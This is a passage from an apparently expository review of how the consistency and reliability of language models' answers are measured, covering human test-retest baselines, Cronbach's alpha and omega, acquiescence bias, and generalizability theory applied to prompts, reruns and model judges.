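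People would not score close to 1 even if reversal had no effect, because they change many answers when the questions stay the same, as Park and colleagues' participants did on the personality items. They would score higher within a single session than over two weeks, but probably still below 1.

*Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (Jang, Kwon and Lukasiewicz, 2021) provides a small human baseline for a different change of order. Five people judged pairs of labelled sentences in both orders, deciding, for example, whether one sentence follows from the other. Depending on the task, they gave the same judgment 92 to 98% of the time. On one inference task they scored 96%, while the language models of the time scored between 44 and 86%. These judgments have right answers and only two or three options, so people would probably be less consistent on a six-point attitude scale. That makes a standard near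 1 too strict for the attitude tests, although Qwen's 19% would be poor by any plausible human standard.

### Consistent scores that don't predict behaviour

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* also checked whether the test scores were related to the models' behaviour. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for imaginary candidates called Kelly or Joseph, and the researchers counted words that fit gender stereotypes. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to people who described themselves as white or Black. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

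The models that behaved worst on the first two tasks tended to score best on the matching tests. Within most model families, larger models scored lower on the racism test but steered Black users more strongly towards poorer neighbourhoods. The gap between the neighbourhoods suggested to white and Black users, measured on an index that combines income, unemployment and similar measures, was 0.86 for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and 3.21 for the 72-billion-parameter version. A likely reason is that a blunt statement about race triggers a model's safety training and a request for housing advice does not.

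A researcher who looked only at the questionnaires would have missed this and found a sensible pattern, because scores on the sexism and racism tests correlated at 0.47 across models, much as they do in people. The study contrasts the models with people, whose scores do have some connection to their behaviour. But the 144 participants didn't write any reference letters, so the evidence for that connection comes from other research with other tasks.

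### How often people repeat a moral judgment

People should do relatively well on consistency tests that use moral questions, because they expect each other to be consistent about them. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) point out in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* that nobody minds if a diner orders pasta one day and pizza the next. But people expect someone who condemns capital punishment one day and accepts it the next to have a reason.

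In one study, 288 people rated six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five, using a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". About a week later, they rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed to make the dilemmas harder to recognize. The correlation between the two rounds was 0.66. The rating changed in 49% of cases, and in 14% it crossed to the other side of the scale. Ratings that switched sides moved by 3.6 points on average, which is more than a slight drift over the midpoint. The same answers could be reported as 51% consistent if any change counts as inconsistency, or 86% consistent if only a switch of sides does.

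The dilemmas don't seem unusually hard to answer consistently. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two studies that retested people on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, the morality test the 17 models took. The test-retest correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.82.

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) had people choose which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two experiments, 52 people took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients came up twice in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the details shuffled. People made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on the three easy pairs and 86 to 88% of the time on the three hard ones. Only five of the 52 made the same choice every time on all six pairs.

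The 86% figure makes people seem more consistent than they were, because a person's usual choice is by definition the one made at least half the time. If everyone made their usual choice 86% of the time, two answers from the same person would match only 76% of the time (0.86² + 0.14²). But some people never changed their choice and a few chose almost at random, and allowing for that spread raises the estimated match rate to about 80%.

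People took longer over the choices that went against their usual one, so haste doesn't explain the changes. They changed their answers most often when their other choices implied that the two patients had nearly equal claims. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people and found that participants departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some came to rely on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on, which could be a considered change of mind, while others just seemed to vary.

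People who label data also disagree with themselves. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators each labelled 80 items a second time without being told which were repeats. One kept the same label on 61 items (76%) and the other on 67 (84%). Most of the changes were between labels other than "annoying", so the annotators were consistent about whether an item was annoying on 91% and 98% of the items, respectively.

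Changes can also follow a pattern that a percentage doesn't show. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert reader and three families of models divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's role in the story, then repeat the task. The reader went through much the same roles each time but started them one segment earlier or later, while the models started them in the same places. This shows that label changes aren't always random, but one reader and three myths can't establish a general difference between people and models.

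### Six askings and four scores

Suppose people repeat a yes-or-no answer 80% of the time, roughly their rate on the hard kidney cases. How often would they give the same answer six times, as models had to in the paraphrase test by Lunardi and colleagues?

If people give the same answer 80% of the time when asked a two-option question twice, how often they would give the same answer six times depends on how their uncertainty is spread across questions. If they are equally uncertain about every question, they give their usual answer about 89% of the time (0.887² + 0.113² ≈ 0.80), and all six answers match on about 49% of the questions (0.887⁶). If they instead have settled answers to 60% of the questions and toss a coin on the rest, much as in Converse's two-group model, two answers still match 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5). But all six match on about 61% of the questions (0.6 + 0.4 ×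 1/32), because six coin tosses agree one time in 32.

| Scoring rule | Every question equally shaky | 60% settled, 40% coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Two answers match | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa for two answers | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Share of the six answers that agree with the majority | 89% | 86% |
| All six answers match | 49% | 61% |

Cohen's kappa is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. The table assumes that "yes" and "no" are equally common. With a pass mark of 85%, these people would pass under the majority rule but fail badly if all six answers had to match. Which column is more consistent also differs between the last two rows.

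The models tested by Lunardi and colleagues gave matching answers on all six versions about 70 to 85% of the time, which is higher than the figures in both columns. But the models were answering multiple-choice questions with right answers, while the 80% comes from hard moral choices. People would surely repeat their answers more often on simple factual questions, such as the capital of France.

Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, show how much the rule matters for real models. They asked five models 200 opinion questions in six wordings each, at temperature 0. All five scored high under the majority rule, and the best three scored about 90%. On kappa, those three scored between 0.64 and 0.67, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored only 0.31.

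Kappa can fall this far when a model gives nearly the same answer to everything. If a model answers "yes" to 90% of questions, two of its answers to the same question would match 82% of the time by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually match 88% of the time, kappa is 0.06/0.18, or 0.33. A model that answers "yes" half the time and matches itself on 83% of questions has lower raw agreement but a kappa of 0.66.

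No people answered these 200 questions, so we can't tell whether 90% is good. Under a similar rule, people scored about 86% on the hard kidney cases and 99% on the easy ones. A researcher could make a model that scores 90% look better or worse than people by choosing hard or easy questions.

### What a fair baseline needs

At a minimum, people and models should answer the same items under the same scoring rule. If people can answer only yes or no, the researcher should take a single yes or no from the model too, or ask people how strongly they lean each way.

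The baseline also has to come from repeating the question to the same person. Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, had 25 to 30 people rate each of 210 everyday inferences, such as how likely it is that a highway accident made traffic worse than usual. Eight reasoning models rated each one 30 times, and their ratings almost always varied less than the people's. This matters for models that stand in for a population, but it doesn't show whether they are more consistent than a person, because 30 people who disagree with each other may each give the same rating every time they are asked.

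Pooled results can also make individuals look more consistent than they are. When a new group of people rated 30 of the same items, their average ratings correlated at 0.98 with the first group's. Averaging cancels out most of the inconsistency in each person's ratings, so this correlation doesn't show that any one person would give the same rating twice.

In one of the hard kidney cases, 53% of all choices favoured one patient and 47% the other. Two choices drawn at random from the whole group would match about half the time, while two choices by the same person matched about 80% of the time. Researchers should therefore score each person separately before averaging, as Moore and colleagues did. It would also help to report where a model falls among those individual scores, because "more consistent than 30% of people" is more informative than "not an outlier".

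Choosing how long to wait between tests is harder. Participants in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* saw both versions of each test in one session, with other tests in between to distract them, and the paper acknowledges that some may have remembered their answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong waited a week, which makes remembering less likely but leaves more time for real change. A short gap with filler questions is probably the better match for rerunning a model in a new session, and a longer gap is probably better for a model tested weeks apart after different conversations.

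Attention checks matter because careless participants make any model look good by comparison. Moore and colleagues dropped 30 of 195 people. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong dropped 67 of 461 in the first round of their study and 68 of the 356 who came back for the second. But strict checks and repeated sessions leave an unusually patient group. Keswani and colleagues started with 1,410 people, and only 404 passed every check and completed at least three sessions. Results like theirs are a reasonable baseline for a model, but they come from people who are paying attention and shouldn't be mistaken for how people usually fill in surveys.

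A perfectly consistent respondent won't always score 100% on a consistency test, so researchers need to know what score one would get. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions predicted the same choice. Models of the same person agreed on about 80% of cases. When the researchers ran the procedure on a simulated decision-maker that followed one fixed rule throughout, agreement was only 89%, so more than half of the apparent inconsistency in people came from the method.

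### Should models have to do better than people?

Human scores measure how consistent people are, but they don't establish how consistent anyone ought to be. If two judgments of the same act in the same circumstances contradict each other, at least one is wrong, whether a person or a model makes them. We tolerate such contradictions in people partly because we have no choice, but models are easier to improve. A developer can have a model answer the same question several times, with the options in different orders, before it gives a final answer.

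High stakes can also justify holding models to a higher standard than people. Boerstler and colleagues note that a decision-maker may be indifferent between two kidney patients, but the patients still care who is chosen. It would be hard to defend giving the kidney to whichever patient the software listed last. Hospital ethics committees have arbitrary preferences too, but these vary between committees and so partly cancel out. If thousands of hospitals used the same model, a bias toward the last option would push every close decision toward the patient listed last.

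The argument is much weaker when the question is whether models reason or hold values at all. Smolin and Wilder's point about belief also applies here. We can't sensibly require models to be more consistent than people are, unless we are prepared to conclude that people don't have values either.

Demanding very high consistency could also make models worse. In experiments by Jang and colleagues, one small model was 100% consistent on a task because it labelled every pair of sentences "equivalent". Training a model mainly to repeat itself might encourage this behaviour. Some inconsistency in people also comes from thinking again, which we usually want to encourage. That also excuses a model that changes its answer after a user raises a good objection, but not one that answers the same question differently in separate sessions with no new information.

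Higher standards therefore make most sense for decisions that affect other people and for changes that plainly shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options. Even then, giving the same answer every time isn't always best. If two patients have almost equal claims, a model that always picks the same one is consistent, but it hides how close the decision was. The model would be more useful if it reported a near tie every time and left people to settle it by a rule they agreed on in advance.

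## Reliability coefficients for multi-item scales

Most of the tests described so far compare two answers to the same question. Internal consistency is the agreement between answers to different items on one scale, such as "I worry about things" and "I get nervous easily". In their review, Ye and colleagues report that models often score above 0.8 on Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency, when they take personality tests with fixed answer options, even though small changes to the prompt shift their answers.

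### How Cronbach's alpha works

Suppose four people rate four statements about anxiety from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 18 |
| Ben | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 14 |
| Carla | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| David | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Variance | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 20 |

For a scale with k items, the formula is:

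α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the totals)

Here the item variances add up to 6, so alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 6/20), or 0.93. If the items were uncorrelated, each person's high and low answers would tend to offset each other, so the variance of the totals would be about 6 and alpha would be about 0. Researchers usually treat an alpha of 0.70 as acceptable.

Alpha also rises with the number of items. If the items have equal variances and correlate at only 0.13 on average, a four-item scale has an alpha of 0.37, but a 60-item scale has an alpha of 0.90. A long questionnaire can therefore have a high alpha even if its items are only weakly correlated.

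### What omega adds

Alpha equals the reliability of the total only if every item reflects the trait equally strongly and the errors are unrelated. McDonald's omega drops the requirement of equal strength. The researcher first fits a factor model, in which each answer is the trait multiplied by a loading, plus error. The loading measures how strongly that item reflects the trait. If the trait has a variance of 1:

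ω = (sum of the loadings)² / variance of the totals

Suppose four items, each with a variance of 1, have loadings of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. The square of the summed loadings is 5.76 and the error variances sum to 2.26, so the variance of the total score is 8.02. Omega is 5.76/8.02, or 0.72, while alpha is 0.67.

Both coefficients are hard to interpret if the items don't share a single factor. Imagine a 20-item scale with ten items about anxiety and ten about taxes. If items on the same topic correlate at 0.5 and items on different topics don't correlate at all, alpha is still 0.86. (Some versions of omega separate a general trait from narrower topics within it, but they too depend on the factor model being right.)

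The respondents also have to differ. If four respondents all gave Anna's answers, their totals would have no variance, and the formula would divide by zero.

### Creating a sample from a model

Ye and colleagues point out that some researchers treat a model as an individual, while others treat it as a population that yields a different respondent for each prompt. Cronbach's alpha requires a population of respondents, which researchers can create from repeated runs, many models or personas.

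If a researcher treats repeated runs of one model as different people, alpha depends on whether the items share a session. Suppose a model answers ten anxiety items 100 times, with each item in a new session. The answers vary only because of sampling, and the answer to one item in a run is unrelated to the answers to the others. The items are therefore uncorrelated, and alpha is close to 0 however steady the model is. If the model answers all ten items of a run in one session, it can match later answers to earlier ones, and this alone raises alpha.

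When the respondents are many different models, alpha shows whether the models that agree most with one item also agree most with the others. This design is the closest to a survey of people, but models aren't independent draws from a population. Several may come from one developer and share training data, and adding one unusual model can raise alpha just by widening the range of scores.

When one model answers as different personas, alpha measures how coherently it plays them. A character who is nervous on one item should also be nervous on the rest. A high alpha may reflect the model having learned which statements go together, and it doesn't measure how consistently the model answers without a persona.

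### Two kinds of persona

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, used personas to make the best-known case that models' personality scores can be reliable. They created 1,250 profiles by combining 50 short biographies with five ways of introducing an item and five ways of presenting the answer scale. For each profile, the model answered a 300-item questionnaire one item at a time, and the researchers recorded the answer option to which it gave the highest probability.

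The largest instruction-tuned model in the original study, Google's Flan-PaLM 540B, had alphas of 0.95 to 0.98 on the five traits. A later version of the paper added GPT-4o, which scored 0.95 to 0.97. Base models did far worse. None of the three base versions of Llama 2 exceeded 0.07, although the chat version of the largest one scored 0.81 to 0.93.

These results show that instruction tuning helps a model give related answers to related items. They are weaker evidence about personality, partly because the questionnaire has 60 items per trait. Sensitivity to format could also look like reliability. Each profile kept the same answer format throughout, so a format that pushed a model towards the desirable end of every trait would create differences between profiles on all the items and raise alpha.

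Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same 13 scales with two kinds of persona and found that reliability depended heavily on the kind used. With 150 short biographies like those above, GPT-4 reached 0.70 on all 13 scales and GPT-3.5 on 11. With 1,000 personas based on real respondents to a British survey, GPT-4 reached 0.70 on only four scales and GPT-3.5 on three. Some values were between 0.10 and 0.50.

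Petrov and colleagues conclude that these models are poor at simulating individuals. The low alphas may also mean that the personas were too alike. Their descriptions mostly listed facts such as age, occupation, income and number of children, which reveal little about whether someone is anxious. Both models' answers bunched on the desirable side of the scale, as we would expect if the models gave most of these people a similar, pleasant personality. Careless or random answering is a less likely cause, because the temperature was 0.

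With the short biographies, by contrast, scores on different traits correlated much more strongly than they do in people. A model may have answered every item based on how pleasant or unpleasant the character seemed overall. This would produce a high alpha on all five traits even if the model's answers did not distinguish between them.

### High alphas without the expected factors

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the factor model behind these coefficients held. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a chat version of Llama 2 each answer a 60-item personality questionnaire under 100 personas. Averaged over the five traits, alpha ranged from 0.70 to 0.94 depending on the model and on whether it could see its earlier answers, compared with 0.87 for humans.

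Sühr and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well a proposed set of factors reproduces the correlations between items. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index (CFI), is 1 for a perfect fit, and researchers usually want at least 0.95. For a model with one factor per trait, the CFI on the language models' data was between 0.24 and 0.58. They conclude that neither alpha nor omega can be interpreted as reliability here.

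Human answers to a similar questionnaire also fell short of 0.95, scoring 0.71, and fit indices tend to be low when a long questionnaire has only 100 respondents. But the human data fit well, or nearly so, once the researchers allowed for narrower traits and a tendency to agree. With the same adjustments, the software couldn't find a solution for the language models' data. In a simpler analysis of the human data, the items for each trait clustered on their own factor, but none of the three language models reproduced this pattern.

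Serapio-García and colleagues found a similar mismatch in some of their data. For the instruction-tuned version of Mixtral 8x7B, most alphas were above 0.90, but fewer than 45% of the items belonged to the expected factor. For Flan-PaLM 540B and GPT-4o, over 72% did. They treat this factor analysis as exploratory because their profiles reused the same 50 biographies, so the variation wasn't random enough. That objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their omegas, which come from a factor model.

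### Agreeing with everything

A tendency to agree with items can raise or lower alpha, depending on whether the items are all worded in the same direction. Suppose four items measure anxiety, and each answer is the sum of the respondent's anxiety, a tendency to agree, and random error. These three parts are unrelated, and each has a variance of 1.

If all four items describe an anxious person, each item has a variance of 3, so the item variances add up to 12. The totals contain four times the anxiety and four times the tendency to agree, so their variance is 16 + 16 + 4, or 36. Alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 12/36), or 0.89.

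If two of the items instead describe a calm person, the researcher reverses their scores before adding up the items. A tendency to agree then raises two of the scores and lowers the other two, so its effects cancel in the totals, and the variance of the totals drops to 20. The tendency still adds to the variance of each item, and alpha falls to 4/3 × (1 − 12/20), or 0.53.

| What differs between respondents, besides error | All items point the same way | Half the items reversed |
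|---|---|---|
| Anxiety only | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Anxiety and agreeing | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Agreeing only | 0.80 | −1.33 |

In the bottom row, the scale doesn't measure anxiety, yet it has a respectable alpha of 0.80 when all the items are keyed in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues attributed most of the variation between models to response bias, so samples made up of different models may be closer to this row than to the top one.

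*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports that the extraversion scale of a standard human questionnaire had an alpha of 0.17 across the 25 models. When Contreras kept only the items that describe an extravert, alpha rose to 0.93. Contreras attributes the low figure to models agreeing both with those items and with items that describe the opposite, and used the shortened scale from then on. But the higher alpha doesn't show that the shortened scale measures extraversion. Agreeing with any of the remaining items raises the extraversion score, so differences in how readily models agree could produce a high alpha by themselves.

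Negative alphas also occur in practice. In the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, the base model PaLM 62B had alphas from −0.55 to 0.67, while its omegas were all close to 1. This may be because the model gave similar answers to opposite statements. Some software for omega automatically reverses any item that correlates negatively with the rest, which would turn this failure into a nearly perfect score.

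Alpha isn't affected if all respondents are equally inclined to agree, because adding the same amount to everyone's answers leaves every variance unchanged. Sühr and colleagues measured this tendency separately, without personas. After reversing the scores of the opposite items, they subtracted the average score on those items from the average on the others. A respondent who strongly agreed with everything would score 4, and the average among about a million people was close to 0. GPT-4 scored 0.6, higher than 89% of people, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored 1.5. If the personas shared this tendency to a similar degree, it would not have affected their alphas.

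### A questionnaire for language models

The poor results for human questionnaires might mean only that human personality traits are the wrong thing to measure in a model. Contreras therefore wrote 240 statements about what models do, such as how much unrequested background they provide and how readily they refuse. Twenty-five models from 17 developers each rated every statement 30 times in separate sessions at temperature 1. Contreras averaged the ratings and kept 100 statements that formed five groups.

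| Scale | Alpha | Correlation with human ratings of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| Deference | 0.97 | −0.10 |
| Guardedness | 0.94 | −0.14 |
| Boldness | 0.93 | 0.10 |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The very high alphas describe the average of 30 runs, not a single run, because averaging removes most of the sampling noise. Contreras also chose the statements because they correlated with each other, which can inflate alpha. Recalculating alpha on the 15 runs not used to choose them hardly changed it, but those runs came from the same 25 models, whose scores were nearly identical in both halves. Statements that correlated by chance in one half would therefore do so again in the other, and only testing new models could rule out such chance correlations. Somewhat reassuringly, at least 90 of the 100 statements stayed in their original groups when any one developer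 was left out. The strict five-factor model fitted about as badly as those in the earlier study of human questionnaires, with a CFI of 0.53.

To check the scores against behaviour, Contreras gave each model 20 everyday requests, five times each, and had 151 people rate 300 of the replies on the same five qualities. The correlations between these ratings and the models' self-descriptions averaged 0.09. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. The verbosity scale came closest to matching the human ratings, but its correlation with the number of words a model wrote was only 0.12.

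The human ratings were noisy, and with only 25 models each correlation is uncertain. The correlation for verbosity could plausibly be anywhere from −0.18 to 0.70. But noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Three language models that rated the replies agreed moderately well with people (average correlation 0.51). The human ratings were most reliable for guardedness, yet its correlation with self-description was slightly negative.

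The questionnaires on sexism and racism described earlier also failed to predict how models behaved. Contreras's results make it harder to attribute such failures to the use of human traits. They also suggest caution about using models to check other models. On responsiveness, self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people, so a researcher who relied on the language models' ratings would have concluded that the scale worked.

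### Why alpha can't detect a wording effect

Alpha uses one version of each item, so it can't show whether people would answer a reworded version the same way. Suppose the four people in the first table take a reworded questionnaire, and Anna gives the answers David gave the first time while David gives hers. Ben and Carla swap answers too. Alpha is 0.93 both times, because it doesn't depend on who gave which row of answers. But the most anxious person on one version is the least anxious on the other, and the two sets of totals correlate at −1.

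Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, compared models' answers to different versions of the same item. They turned 39 psychological questionnaires into 693 yes-or-no questions, then reversed the meaning of each by adding a word such as "not" or by rephrasing it. A consistent model should change its answer when the meaning is reversed. Ten of the 15 models changed their answers about as often as random answering would, or less often.

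Most of the models scored much higher when the researchers only swapped the order of "Yes" and "No", keeping their answers more than 70% of the time. But a model that always answers "Yes" would score 100% on that test and 0% on the test that reverses the questions' meanings. Only GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Flan-T5-XL scored at least 60% on all four of the study's consistency tests.

Shu and colleagues didn't test people on these questions. Some people would probably fail too, as the survey experiment on the causes of crime suggests. A person who is neither outgoing nor reserved can sensibly say no to both descriptions. The models were also small or old by current standards.

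Besides the 240 statements, Contreras's newer models answered 60 items in which they read about a situation and chose which of four replies they would give. Contreras wrote both sets to cover the same 12 kinds of behaviour, but the scores from the two formats had an average correlation of −0.07, so a model's rank on the statements didn't help predict its rank on the situations. The formats differ in more than wording, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rewording.

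## Separating the sources of variation in a model's answers

Rerunning a question detects sampling noise but misses wording effects, and a paraphrase test mixes the two. Generalizability theory separates them. Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set it out in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), and Robert Brennan later wrote a textbook on it (2001). Classical test theory puts all error into a single term, E, while generalizability theory divides E according to where the error comes from, as Brennan explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003).

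### Crossing wordings with repeats

Suppose a researcher wants to know how strongly a model agrees with each of 100 statements about social issues. The researcher writes five templates, such as "How far do you agree that ...?" and "Rate your support for the claim that ...", puts every statement into every template, and asks each version twice in separate sessions. This is a crossed design, because every question appears in every wording. Each answer is then a sum of five parts:

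answer = overall average + question + wording + question-by-wording + repetition

The question part is how far the model's typical answer to that question lies from its overall average. The wording part is the amount by which a template raises or lowers all the answers. The question-by-wording part is a shift that a template causes on one question only, for example if "support" sounds too strong for a statement about abortion but not for one about parks. The repetition part is whatever changes between two identical requests. (If each question had its own paraphrases instead of shared templates, the researcher couldn't separate the wording part from the question-by-wording part.)

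The researcher estimates the variance of each part by comparing pairs of answers. Suppose the answers under any one template have a variance of 1.00 across questions. Two answers to the same version of a question share the question part and the question-by-wording part, and their covariance is 0.85. Two answers to the same question under different templates share only the question part, so their covariance, 0.60, is the variance between questions. The question-by-wording variance is then 0.85 − 0.60 = 0.25, and the repetition variance is 1.00 − 0.85 = 0.15.

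The researcher can now work out how reliable other designs would be without running them. Averaging several answers leaves the question variance as it is, divides the question-by-wording variance by the number of wordings, and divides the repetition variance by the total number of answers:

reliability = 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.25/wordings + 0.15/answers)

| Design | Calls per question | Error variance | Reliability |
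|---|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked once | 1 | 0.400 | 0.60 |
| One wording, asked ten times | 10 | 0.265 | 0.69 |
| Five wordings, asked twice each | 10 | 0.065 | 0.90 |
| Ten wordings, asked once each | 10 | 0.040 | 0.94 |

The last three designs cost the same. Repeating one wording helps little because every repeat contains the same question-by-wording error, and even a million repeats would only bring reliability up to 0.71. (The Spearman–Brown formula, an older way to predict the effect of more measurements, would give 0.94 for any ten calls because it treats all error alike.)

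A researcher who used only one wording would not notice the problem. Two averages of ten repeats each would correlate at 0.98, because the wording's effects on the answers are the same in both averages and look like real differences between questions.

The table leaves out the wording part, which moves all the answers together and so doesn't affect which statements the model agrees with most. The wording part matters if the researcher wants to report the level of agreement. If it had a variance of 0.10, the reliability of the level would be 0.62 for ten repeats of one wording and 0.88 for five wordings asked twice each. Brennan calls the coefficient for rankings the generalizability coefficient and the one for levels the index of dependability. Like other reliability coefficients, both rise if the questions differ more.

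### Adding the choice of model

The same method can include more sources of variation. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) applies it to simulated data in which three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English, using four prompts and five runs each. The figures therefore illustrate the arithmetic and aren't evidence about real models. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed very well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.93. But when differences between prompts and between models counted as error, a single grade had a reliability of 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, and four calls spread over two prompts and two models raised it to 0.88.

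Differences between models should count as error when a claim is about capable models in general, but not when it is only about the models tested. With all four prompts and all three models, reliability was 0.93 for the general claim and 0.98 for a claim about those three alone. A researcher studying the opinions of one particular model has no reason to average over others, so the errors to reduce are those from wording and repetition.

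### Judges and wordings in a safety benchmark

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) applies the theory to tests of language models under the name "total evaluation error". One test it examines is AILuminate, a benchmark that checks whether chatbots' replies are safe. Three language models judged 141 replies from four chatbots.

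The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the benchmark's average score. Another 16.7% came from judges disagreeing about particular replies, and 20.8% from differences between replies within the same category of hazard. The wording of the judging prompt contributed less than 0.5%. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost of one judge and one prompt. Using three judges, five prompts and eight repeats would cost 120 times as much as one judge and one prompt, and would reduce the error by only another 5%.

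Researchers usually calculate a standard error from the number of test items alone. In Messing's applications to safety and political ideology, this error was 53 to 70% too small, so an accurate margin of error would be roughly two to three times as wide. Collecting more items can make the problem worse. Messing had models judge pairs of chatbot replies from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two replies. With one judge, one prompt and 2,000 pairs, the usual 95% interval contained the average over all judges and prompts only 78% of the time. Adding pairs narrowed the interval but left it centred on the results of that one judge and prompt.

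### Why wording matters more in opinion studies

The wording share of below 0.5% and the large effects in opinion studies seem to conflict mostly because they are percentages of different things. The wording share is a percentage of the variation in answers, while the 62% from the attitude tests, for example, is the percentage of answers that 17 models kept when the options were reversed.

Messing's percentages refer to the variance of an average over 141 replies. If a new prompt makes one reply look safer and another less safe, the average hardly changes. In the worked example, the question-by-wording variance of 0.25 would shrink to less than 0.002 in an average over 141 questions, even with a single wording. For a researcher who wants a model's view on one question, the variance would remain 0.25. Averaging also shrinks repetition noise, which Messing found was large for individual replies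 but contributed less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

The 0.5% understates the effect of wording, even for the average. A further 12.4% came from prompts that affected the judges differently, for example by making one stricter and another more lenient. These shifts partly cancel out across a panel of judges, but a researcher who uses only one judge gets the full shift.

Messing's prompts also varied less than those in most opinion studies. They had to keep the same task, answer format and scoring method, which rules out many of the changes that move opinion answers most. This restriction can greatly reduce the measured effect of prompts. In a second application, on the multiple-choice knowledge test MMLU, accuracy ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3% across four prompts, and all the terms involving prompts made up 2.7% of the variance. Many replies to a fifth prompt were cut off because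 it didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and Messing dropped it. Keeping it and marking those replies wrong would have raised the prompt terms' share of the variance to 70%.

The type of question makes some difference too. Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, applied the same changes to three factual tests and three surveys of opinions or values, using four families of models at temperature 0. They scored consistency as the share of versions that got the most common answer:

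| Change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instructions | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| All changes | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Opinion answers were less stable than factual ones, mostly when the presentation of the options changed. The difference was very small when only a few words changed. The scores for option order are suspiciously low even for factual questions, many of which these models can answer. If the scoring compared letters instead of the options themselves, it would have counted a model as inconsistent for choosing the same option after its letter changed.

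Wording can still matter a great deal on tasks with right answers. For *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, Liu (2026) wrote 20 equivalent prompts asking a model to classify questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number or a place. At temperature 0 and with the same formatting, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 55% to 81% depending on the prompt. Its labels varied less when it rated the truth of political claims, which Liu attributes to that task's reliance on factual knowledge. The scoring may also have helped, because it gave partial credit for agreement when two truth ratings were close, but none when two answer types differed.

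### Opinion questions

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, studied 12 models' answers to ten questions from international values surveys. They measured how much each model's answers varied over ten reruns and over 30 introductory prompts, then compared the sum of the two with the spread between models. The sum was larger in 49 of 117 combinations of model and question (42%). In those cases, one answer can't reliably show that a model's values differ from those of other models.

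The 42% is probably too high. Nguyen and Ahmad added standard deviations, but independent errors add as variances. If each of the two sources of noise has a standard deviation 0.6 times the spread between models, their method gives a ratio of 1.2, which fails, while adding variances gives 0.85, which passes. Their prompts also varied in tone, from friendly to combative, and people might well answer a combative interviewer differently too.

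In some studies, chance variation between identical reruns is the larger source. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), one model played a user and discussed a topic freely with the model under test, and a third model judged the tested model's position. The verdicts matched in 79.1% of identical reruns and in about 73% of cases when a different model played the user, so most of the disagreement came from chance differences in how the conversations went. A researcher using this design would gain more from repeats than the worked example suggests.

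### Decompositions that include people

*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few studies to compare models with people. Seven models labelled 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The researchers kept the definitions and basic instructions the same but varied whether the model gave both labels together, whether it saw one tweet or six at a time, and whether it had to state its confidence. The share of tweets labelled offensive or hateful had a standard deviation of less than 0.4 percentage points between identical runs and about 5.6 points between task designs.

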